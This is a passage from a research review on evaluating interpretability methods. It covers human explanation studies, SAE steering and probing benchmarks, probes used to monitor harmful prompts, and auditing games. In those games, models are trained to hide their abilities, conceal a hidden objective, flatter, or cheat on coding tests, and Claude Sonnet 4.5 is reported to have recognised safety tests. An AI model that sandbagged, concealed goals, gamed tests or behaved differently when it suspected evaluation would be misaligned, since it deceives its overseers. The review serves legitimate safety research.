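The control group should see the same cases and outputs without explanations. Hase and Bansal tested the same people twice, first after they studied examples without explanations and again after they studied the same examples with explanations. Colin and colleagues objected that people may improve through practice alone, so they put each participant in only one group. They also added a group that saw heat-maps computed without the model. If those maps help as much as the real ones, the real ones may help only because people look at the images more carefully.

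Participants also need a reason to try and a clear idea of what counts as success. Paying them for accurate answers provides both, but the three early studies below paid a fixed sum or an hourly wage. Researchers should ask about confidence separately, because people can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Three early studies

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two models. One judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Without explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs on reviews and 71% on records. LIME raised accuracy on the records by 11 percentage points, give or take 9. A method that compares each input with a typical example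 raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 10 points, give or take 9.

Neither the other methods nor a combination of several had a clear effect. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance, so even the two positive results are uncertain. The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions.

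*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that adds up weighted features. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others, and its formula was either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

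People who saw the two-feature model's formula were the best at predicting the price the model would give. But their own price estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. Their estimates would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its predicted price for this apartment was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the odd layout almost removed the difference, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. An explanation can improve simulatability and still make some decisions worse.

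Colin and colleagues tested six attribution methods on 1,150 people online, in three tasks. In the first, a model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM had the highest utility, at 1.34. In the last round, people who had trained with its maps correctly predicted 84% of the model's outputs, while those who had trained without maps predicted 63%. The maps computed without the model scored 0.95. The second task used two families of leaves that most people cannot tell apart, and the best methods scored 1.13. In the third, a model often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and no method helped. Colin and colleagues suspect that a heat-map shows where to look but not what to look for. If it marks a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model uses the ear's width or its pointed tip.

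They then checked whether formal faithfulness scores predicted usefulness. They measured faithfulness by deleting pixels, without the retraining that Hooker and colleagues use. Some of the methods that scored best were among the least useful to people. Six methods are too few to establish a negative relationship, so the result does not show that people are better off with unfaithful explanations. It is still a good reason not to use this score as a substitute for testing people.

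### Language models as participants

Human studies are expensive, so some researchers have language models take the test instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that these stand-ins often ignore the explanations. On several datasets they scored above 0.7 without seeing any explanations or examples. The model under study was wrong on half the cases, so always giving the true label would have scored 0.5. To score above 0.7, the stand-ins must have given the model's wrong answer on at least 40% of the cases it got wrong, presumably because the same cases were hard for both.

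Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut but lets an explanation score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues included a dummy explanation that only revealed which hidden label stood for which class, such as "surgeon" for class 0, and it beat every real method they compared it with. A high score from a simulated participant is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help a person.

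### Better decisions or more trust

Most users want to make a decision with a model's help, not predict its output, so they need to know when to follow it. Over-reliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

An explanation that makes people trust an AI more can improve their decisions or make them worse, depending on how often the AI is right. Suppose an explanation raises the share of correct answers that people accept from 70% to 90%, and the share of wrong answers they accept from 30% to 60%. Each case has two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong one gets the case right. If the AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, people start with 70 correct decisions (56 correct answers accepted and 14 wrong ones rejected) and rise to 80 (72 + 8). If it is right on only 50, they fall from 70 (35 + 35) to 65 (45 + 20). Over-reliance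 doubles in both examples, so researchers have to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, as well as accuracy.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people with fact-checking. In the study, 208 people saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a control group saw only a restatement of the verdict and score. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

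| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Rated helpfulness (1–5) | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

The differences in use of the verdict were not statistically significant, and neither confidence nor trust changed. But people found the explanations helpful and read fewer of the documents. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found a similar pattern with eye tracking. Explanations drew participants' attention away from the shift plan they were meant to check, but didn't change how much advice they accepted. Saving effort is a benefit if the explanation is accurate, but people who check less are also less likely to notice an inaccurate one.

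In other studies, explanations did affect confidence. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) studied Shapley values, which divide a model's score among its input features. Suppose a fraud score is 10 when the model is given neither the amount nor the country of a payment, 30 with the amount alone, 20 with the country alone and 60 with both. Adding the amount raises the score by 20 if it is added first and by 40 if it is added after the country, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. The country's value, calculated the same way, is 20. The two values add up to 50, the full rise from 10 to 60.

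Researchers have to choose how to represent "not knowing" a feature, for example by replacing its value with zero or with values from other payments. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight such choices. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases with or without explanations. No version of the explanations reliably improved accuracy. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half, while another barely changed them.

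The estimates for accuracy are imprecise. For one version with an estimated effect near zero, the 95% interval runs from about 30% lower odds of a correct decision to 50% higher. If analysts were right 70% of the time without explanations, they could be right anywhere from 62% to 78% of the time with them. The formal metrics, including a deletion test of faithfulness, did not predict which explanations analysts found clear or which made them confident. There were no reliable gains in accuracy for the metrics to predict.

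*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) revealed the AI's answer and its explanation in turn to measure the effect of each. Seeing the answer raised people's accuracy to about 50%, far below the AI's 76%. The explanation did not raise accuracy further, although people's confidence rose over the course of the experiment. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

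Explanations usually do not improve people's decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which provided explanations. It found no significant improvement from providing them. An exception is *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which found that explanations citing specific evidence from a quiz question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. Such explanations may help because people can check them against the question.

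Users' opinions cannot replace these measurements. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) reports that three specialists found its tool for comparing explanations useful for avoiding over-trust. Their opinion is a reason to test whether the tool reduces over-reliance, but it is not evidence that it does.

### What an ideal decision-maker could gain

An explanation may fail to help because it is poor, because people use it badly, or because the task leaves little room for improvement. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability* that decision theory can help distinguish these causes. Researchers first specify what the person is uncertain about, how likely each possibility is beforehand, what information the person sees, what they can do, and how each outcome scores. They then calculate the best score anyone could achieve with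 that information.

Suppose an analyst must block or allow 100 payments, 40 of them fraudulent, and scores one point for each correct decision. Someone who knows only these totals should allow everything and score 60. Now suppose the details of the payments contain a suspicious pattern in 32 of the frauds and 6 of the legitimate payments, and nothing else in them is informative. An ideal decision-maker blocks those 38 payments and allows the rest, which gives 32 + 54 = 86 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues call the first score the baseline, *R*₀ here, and the second the benchmark, *R*ₓ. Per payment, the most that anyone can gain from the details is

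*R*ₓ − *R*₀ = 0.86 − 0.60 = 0.26

Suppose real analysts decide 66 of 100 payments correctly when they see the details and the AI's fraud score, and 72 when they also see an explanation. The explanation adds 6 points out of a possible 20. If a random explanation had raised them to 70, only 2 of those 6 points would depend on the real explanation's content. If just 5 of the 100 payments were fraudulent, allowing every payment would score 95. No explanation could then add more than 5 points, so failing to find a benefit would be weak evidence against the explanation.

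The best decision also depends on the scoring. Suppose an analyst loses 10 points for missing a fraud and 1 point for blocking a legitimate payment. Allowing all 62 payments without the pattern would miss 8 frauds and lose 80 points, while blocking them would lose 54. The analyst should therefore block all 100 payments. A researcher who counted correct decisions would score that choice at 40%, even though it was the best one available. Hullman says researchers often make this mistake in user studies by giving people one scoring rule, or none, and judging them by another.

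Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier studies. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They did poorly without explanations, and the benchmark showed that they could improve a lot. Heat-maps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heat-maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so much of the gain may not have depended on which words the real heat-maps highlighted. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgments lacked, and accuracy rose or fell by at most 2 points.

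### Explanations that add no information

The same theory leads to an objection to explanations in general. If *Z* is an explanation computed from an input *X* and the model's prediction *Ŷ*, Guo and colleagues prove that

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

where *R* is the ideal decision-maker's expected score with the information in brackets. The ideal decision-maker can work out the explanation from the input and prediction, so seeing it changes nothing. In the fraud example, a chart might point to the suspicious pattern, but an ideal analyst would have spotted it already.

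By the same argument, the prediction itself adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who has all the model's inputs. Real people have limited time, attention and computing power, so a prediction can still help them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people priced ordinary apartments better with a model than without one. A long number determines its prime factors, but someone who needs the factors still benefits from being told them. Guo and colleagues accept that explanations are useful only to people who fall short of the ideal, and they treat the benchmark as a limit on how much such people can gain.

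The benchmark therefore describes the task and cannot rank explanation methods. Guo and colleagues also calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the explanation alone, but they warn that a ranking based on this calculation may not match how well the methods work for people, which only an experiment can determine.

The proof also applies less directly to white-box methods. It assumes that the input and prediction determine the explanation, which is true for a single known model. But an auditor may not know whether a model is sound or relies on a shortcut, and Barez and colleagues warn that its outputs may not reveal this. An explanation of the internals would then give even an ideal reasoner new information, unless that reasoner could already inspect the weights.

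Guo and colleagues tried a related audit, in which the auditor had to decide from a model's text and its most important SAE features whether the model's training data had included toxic comments. Showing the auditor five features raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, well short of the benchmark. The auditor was a language model, so the experiment did not measure how much the features would help a person.

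## Whether the method beats simpler alternatives

An interpretation can be true, repeatable and clear to its readers, and still not be worth the trouble if something simpler does the same job. The practical utility of a method is how much better it does at a task than the best simpler method with the same budget:

practical utility = score of the method − best score of any simpler method at equal cost

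Suppose a model sometimes answers English questions in French. Engineers find a neuron that detects French, and when they switch it off, 98% of the model's replies are in the right language. When they add a line to the prompt instead, 99% are. The neuron's practical utility is −1 percentage point, even though the engineers identified it correctly and switching it off helps. Both methods must get equal effort, because most methods improve with effort. If the engineers spent two days looking for the neuron, the fair comparison is the best prompt they could have written in two days.

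In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) use a broader standard. They call interpretability work actionable if its findings guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, and they rate it on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action helps. "This neuron could help with language errors" is low on both. "Set this neuron to zero whenever the prompt is in English" is concrete, but it isn't validated until someone tries it and measures how often the model still replies in French. In one of their success stories, researchers estimated how much each training demonstration helped or harmed a robot's performance, removed the harmful ones, and got the best results so far with 33% of the original data.

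The companion post *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026) places most existing work at the low end of both dimensions. It doesn't require exploratory research to have immediate uses, since nobody knows yet which techniques will prove useful. But it argues that work meant to change a model's behaviour should compete with prompting and fine-tuning, and it calls comparing interpretability methods only with one another "grading on a curve".

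### Steering a model towards a concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made this comparison for SAEs and other methods on two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts per layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the published descriptions of SAE features. The task was to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

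score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. A single 0 makes the overall score 0, so a model that keeps writing about the bridge and ignores the question scores 0.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects whether a text contains the concept. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, as with the detection score for feature descriptions.

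| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0.5–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning a few added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
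| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

Difference in means is about the simplest white-box method. It averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat SAEs at both tasks. Prompting beat every other method at steering, by a wider margin on the larger model.

Simply counting words reached 0.914 on detection, so the detection results are less impressive than they look. A language model wrote the test texts and presumably used telltale words. The table also shows that a direction that detects a concept well may be poor for steering, since the linear probe was among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering.

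One clear advantage of SAEs is that nobody has to name the concepts in advance. The other white-box methods in the table needed 144 examples per concept, but a language model can write all 144 for less than a cent. A small SAE has about 16,000 features, and examples for that many concepts would cost under $140, not counting training.

Defenders of SAEs replied that Wu and colleagues had steered with the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that most features either respond to a concept in the input or promote one in the output, but few do both. Keeping only features with a strong effect on the output nearly tripled the SAE score. SAEs then beat every other method that works on activations in one layer, and reached 90.7% of the best one's score in another. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also selected features by their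 effect on the model's predictions, which more than doubled the average score, from 0.133 to 0.328 on the smaller Gemma and from 0.142 to 0.289 on the larger one. Prompts had still scored much higher on the same models, at about 0.7 and 1.07.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed the descriptions. They matched features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, instead of having a language model describe each feature. A feature that fires often in posts tagged "baseball", and rarely elsewhere, gets the label "baseball". With the best-matched features, SAE steering scored close to LoRA on several forums. On the concept score alone, SAEs did nearly as well as prompting, which is good evidence that the new labels describe what the features do.

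The comparison with LoRA is weaker. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from Wu and colleagues, who had measured it on different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to work into a poem than a typical SAE description, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The procedure also selects which concepts to test, keeping at most 50 well-matched feature-label pairs at a time. The results therefore show that SAEs can steer towards some concepts, but a user usually wants a particular concept, which may not be one of them.

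Choosing features is still an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) shows experimentally that picking the features with the highest statistical scores misses other good ones, because an SAE may split one concept across several similar features. Those features point in nearly the same direction as a linear probe for the concept. But a researcher with the labelled texts to train that probe could also compute a difference in means, so the SAE loses its main advantage.

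Even taking these replies into account, SAEs do not match prompting overall. Jørgensen and Hansen object that the baseline can seem unfair because developers train models to follow prompts. That training explains why prompting works so well, but it is irrelevant to someone who just wants poems about baseball. They themselves describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

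### Reading a concept from the activations

SAEs looked more promising for classification. If a model's activations are a mixture of a few meaningful features, a classifier that uses only those features should need less data and be less easily misled by coincidences. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or grammatical sentences. They trained classifiers on up to 128 SAE features and compared them with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression, the usual linear probe.

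With enough SAEs to choose from, one will beat the baseline on the test data by luck. So they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on separate validation data, and only then looks at the test score. They then asked whether this person does better with SAEs among the options. Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner would pick the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test than with the ordinary probe.

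With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples or making one class rare, and SAEs still gave no average improvement. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAEs did not help when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French translations because it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

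An earlier study by Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed how such a result could arise. When every method read only the last token of a text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. They won on 19.6% when they could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text while the ordinary probes still read only the last token. Once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, that share fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline, even though they had wanted SAEs to win.

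Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a task with an obvious use, detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks to get past a model's refusals, and the test used jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

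A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed about half the gap for single features. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one on the activations themselves, so the reconstruction must have lost some of the relevant information. After these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

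Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who has used SAE features to remove bias from classifiers, objected that this was the wrong test. Even a perfect SAE, with a clear feature for every concept in the model, might not give better classifiers than an ordinary probe. The experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. Marks would rather test cases where people use their understanding of the features. For example, someone could delete the gender features from a profession classifier without data that separates gender from profession.

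A member of the DeepMind team answered that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept. The decision also rested on several other failures and known flaws in SAEs. The results are good evidence against using SAEs as classifiers, but weak evidence about whether their features are real. Deleting gendered words from the text turned out to be a strong baseline for Marks's own example too, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed.

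### Probes as cheap monitors

SAEs did badly in these comparisons, which also showed how good linear probes are. Smith and colleagues were surprised that such a simple method detected harmful intent so reliably, and suggest using probes to monitor deployed models. In Wu and colleagues' detection test, probes scored 0.940, slightly above the 0.929 scored by a language model that read and rated each text.

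The probe also needs far less compute because it reuses activations that the monitored model computes anyway. If a layer has 4,000 activations per token, a linear probe needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, while a separate monitoring model with two billion parameters needs about two billion. With the same compute, the separate model could read only a tiny fraction of the traffic.

A probe that takes little compute can be useful even if it makes more mistakes than a larger monitor. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, and a probe flags 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It flags 95 harmful and 999 harmless prompts. Fewer than one in ten flagged prompts is harmful, so a flag alone doesn't justify blocking a user. But the larger monitor then has to check only 1,094 prompts instead of 100,000, and the probe misses only five harmful prompts.

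The training data affects how well the good test results carry over to real traffic. Smith and colleagues found that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. A probe could have learned to detect brackets, so the researchers removed these differences first. A probe trained on data with such a flaw may get an excellent test score but be useless as a monitor. The prompts also came from collections and templates, not from attackers trying to defeat this probe.

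Marks would not count this as a success for interpretability, because a probe used only as a classifier, without anyone looking at the direction it has learned, is ordinary machine learning. That seems right as far as understanding is concerned, since the probe flags a prompt without explaining anything. But access to the model's activations is still clearly useful in practice here.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

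SAEs may be more useful than probes when researchers don't know what they are looking for, because SAEs don't need examples of the thing to detect. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's change of approach, Nanda describes SAEs as "actually pretty great" for coming up with hypotheses, though they do worse than probes and steering vectors when the concept is already known.

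Smith and colleagues noticed the brackets through SAE features. Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset for telling human writing from a chatbot's. One of the best features fired mostly on punctuation, and the chatbot's texts turned out to be more likely to end with a full stop. In a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, another feature often conflicted with the labels, and the labels were often wrong. Three language models, by majority vote, rejected 25% of 1,000 labels. On those sentences the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which had been trained on the faulty labels.

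Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression could have exposed both problems. When they ran the probe for chatbot writing over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most to punctuation. But by then they knew what to look for. A fairer test would give the same flawed dataset to two teams, only one of which has SAEs, and measure how long each takes to find the flaw.

The clearest success Nanda describes used an even simpler method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in Anthropic's safety tests, but it had often identified them as tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and on prompts like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted that direction from its activations while it worked. This seemed to stop the model from treating the situation as a test, so they could measure its behaviour again.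 A prompt is a poor alternative here, because telling the model "this is not a test" may well make it more likely to treat the situation as one. However, Nanda gives no figures for how well a prompt would have done.

### When the model could simply tell you

Suppose an auditor uses an SAE to discover that a model recommends only black cars. If the model would have admitted this when asked, the SAE has added nothing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder, where a white-box tool appears to reveal something hidden that prompting alone would have brought out. They see it in benchmarks including AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours.

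They also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. An investigator wants to predict a model's yes-or-no answer *Y* to a new input *X*. The investigator already has some examples of the model's answers, *D*, and the model's own explanation, *V*. Now add a tool's output, *W*. If *A* is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

0 ≤ *A*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − *A*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(*I*/2)

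*I* is the information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that *W* gives about *Y* beyond what *D*, *V* and *X* already give. If *I* is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the model's explanation of its rule is already true and complete, *I* is zero and no tool can add anything.

In the proof, an ideal investigator always predicts the more likely answer. The tool helps only by changing how likely "yes" seems, so accuracy can rise by no more than the average size of that change. By Pinsker's inequality, shifting a probability by *s* takes at least 2*s*² nats of information, so *I* nats can shift it by at most √(*I*/2) on average.

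For example, suppose "yes" and "no" seem equally likely, and the tool moves the probability of "yes" to 60% half the time and to 40% the other half. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The tool's output carries 0.0201 nats, which allows a gain of at most 10.03 points, so the actual gain is close to the limit. But if the probability starts at 90% and the tool moves it to 95% or 85%, the best prediction is "yes" either way, so accuracy doesn't change even though the tool has provided information.

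The limit, like Guo and colleagues' benchmark, applies only to ideal investigators, so a tool may help a real investigator even if *I* is zero.

### 720 models with hidden rules

To control the confounder, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to follow secret rules. Each model reads ten facts about a car, a film or a request to an AI system, and answers yes or no. The rules are decision trees, which check one fact at a time and branch on its value. A typical rule uses one to four of the facts, for example "yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70". Because the researchers chose the rules, they know which facts matter.

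A third of the models learned to give their true rule as the reason for each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason based on facts their rule doesn't use, such as "yes, because the user is unauthorised". The rest learned only to answer yes or no.

The investigator was a fixed pair of language models. GPT-5.1 saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on those same inputs, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The tools were:

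- **Gradients** of the model's preference for "yes" over "no", added up over the words that state each fact. A refined version called RelP changes how the calculation passes back through the network.
- **Logit lens**, which applies the model's last step to an earlier layer, to see which words the model would predict from there.
- **SAE features**, ranked by their influence on the answer and listed with their published descriptions.
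- **Circuit tracing**, which follows influence from feature to feature through the network.

For comparison, one investigator got only the ten examples. Another also got the model's own explanation, which the researchers obtained by writing "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model continue. A simple program without a language model generated decision trees that fit the ten examples and combined their votes. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, each with a 90% margin of error of about 2 points.

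| Information beyond the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but voting decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

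When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they lied or had learned no explanation, gradients and RelP improved on the ten examples alone by about 3 to 5 points. The other tools stayed within about 2 points of the examples alone and gave no reliable benefit. The investigator who read false explanations did slightly worse than the one who did not.

The voting trees used no internals, yet came within 0.2 points of RelP when explanations were false. If they count as a simpler method, RelP's practical utility is close to zero in that group and 2.6 points in the group without explanations. The trees had an unfair advantage, because the program assumed that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model would not know. But their success also suggests that GPT-5.1 could have learned more from the ten examples.

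RelP was much better at showing which facts matter than at improving predictions. Zhong and colleagues compared the facts named in each guessed rule with those in the true rule. Without explanations, the F1 score was 78% with RelP and 62% with the examples alone. For the most complicated rules, RelP raised the F1 score by 23 points but accuracy by less than 4. Someone can know that the risk score matters without knowing that the cut-off is 70, and ten examples may include no risk scores close to 70. RelP helped most when there were few examples. With three examples instead of ten, it raised accuracy by about 10 points when explanations were false or missing.

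### Why most of the tools did not help

Zhong and colleagues suspected that the other tools were detecting the model's input rather than its decision rule. For 80 of the car models, they examined the score each tool gave to facts such as brand and colour. They then calculated how much of the variation in these scores depended on which fact was being scored, and how much more depended on whether the model's rule used it.

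The rule accounted for 56% of the variation for RelP, 19% for plain gradients, and less than 2.5% for the logit lens and the SAE methods. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which fact was being scored. For instance, "brand" might score high in every model, including those that ignored the brand in their decisions. The model does represent the car's brand, so the output isn't false, but it doesn't help anyone predict the decision.

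The researchers also checked whether using the same tools more cleverly would improve the results. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, try to improve the investigator for about 25 hours, which cost around $600. The agent tested 78 versions and combined RelP with stricter checking, shorter summaries and a program that proposed candidate rules. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points over RelP alone, mostly within the margin of error. The agent discarded more than 45 ideas, including ones based on SAE features and attention weights, and found no new source of information. This makes poor prompts or formatting a less likely explanation for the failures, although one search by one agent cannot rule them out.

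Pando has several limits. It uses a small model, Gemma-2-2B, and its rules depend on a few clearly named facts. Such rules suit gradients, because each fact corresponds to particular words in the input. A real model's hidden motive might depend on something no single word expresses, such as whether the user seems gullible. Investigators also could not choose their own questions, though a real auditor would.

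Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool which fails in such a simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This argument is more convincing for some tools than for others. The SAEs and the circuit tracer relied on features learned from Google's original models, and nobody retrained them for each of the 720 new ones, so they may have had no feature for a rule that the model learned later. The result is relevant to auditors who use ready-made SAEs on a modified model, because they face the same problem. It is weaker evidence about SAEs trained on the model under investigation, which Zhong and colleagues did not test.

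## Searching for behaviours planted in a model

Zhong and colleagues could mark every guess about the Pando models because they had chosen the hidden rules. Blind tests use the same idea for open-ended searches. A red team trains a behaviour into a model, and a blue team has to find it without being told what it is. A referee then compares the blue team's answer with what the red team did. Researchers call the trained model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies biologists study in place of people. With a real model, nobody knows the answer, so auditors who find nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or their search was poor.

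The test also needs some harmless models, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect score by calling every model suspicious. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a blue team five models. Some were trained to hide their abilities during evaluations, and the others were harmless but had odd habits. To win, the team had to be at least 90% confident that each model trained to hide its abilities was doing so, and at most 50% confident that each harmless one was. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. Probes on the activations correctly flagged one model, but the odd habits also set off false alarms.

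### The 2025 auditing game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude to pursue high scores from reward models, which are programs that rate a model's answers during training, instead of doing what people want. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they invented 52 biases for these programs, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate even when it doesn't suit the dish, and taught the model about them. They then trained it to conceal the objective.

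Four teams investigated the model to find its planted objective. The three that had its weights and a sample of its training data found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model text and read its replies, did not. In an interview, Marks spoke of teams spending "a few days" on such audits.

This is good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence for interpretability. The successful teams had training data as well as weights, and someone can search training data for odd statements about chocolate without looking at activations. SAEs did reveal features that were active when the model's processing involved its objective, even on innocent questions. But researchers could also sometimes uncover the objective without access to internals, by having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the data, a study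 would need to give some teams only the weights and others only the data.

A team can't replay a game once it knows the answer, and expert auditors are too scarce for a large experiment. AI agents can start over as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent with chat, a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The researchers found that interpretability and the data search were both key to winning. But they had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

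### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the test from one model to 56. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, scepticism about laws on AI, and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, in two ways, using either example conversations that show the behaviour or invented documents that describe it. They also trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

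The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran this 16 times for each pairing of model and configuration, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

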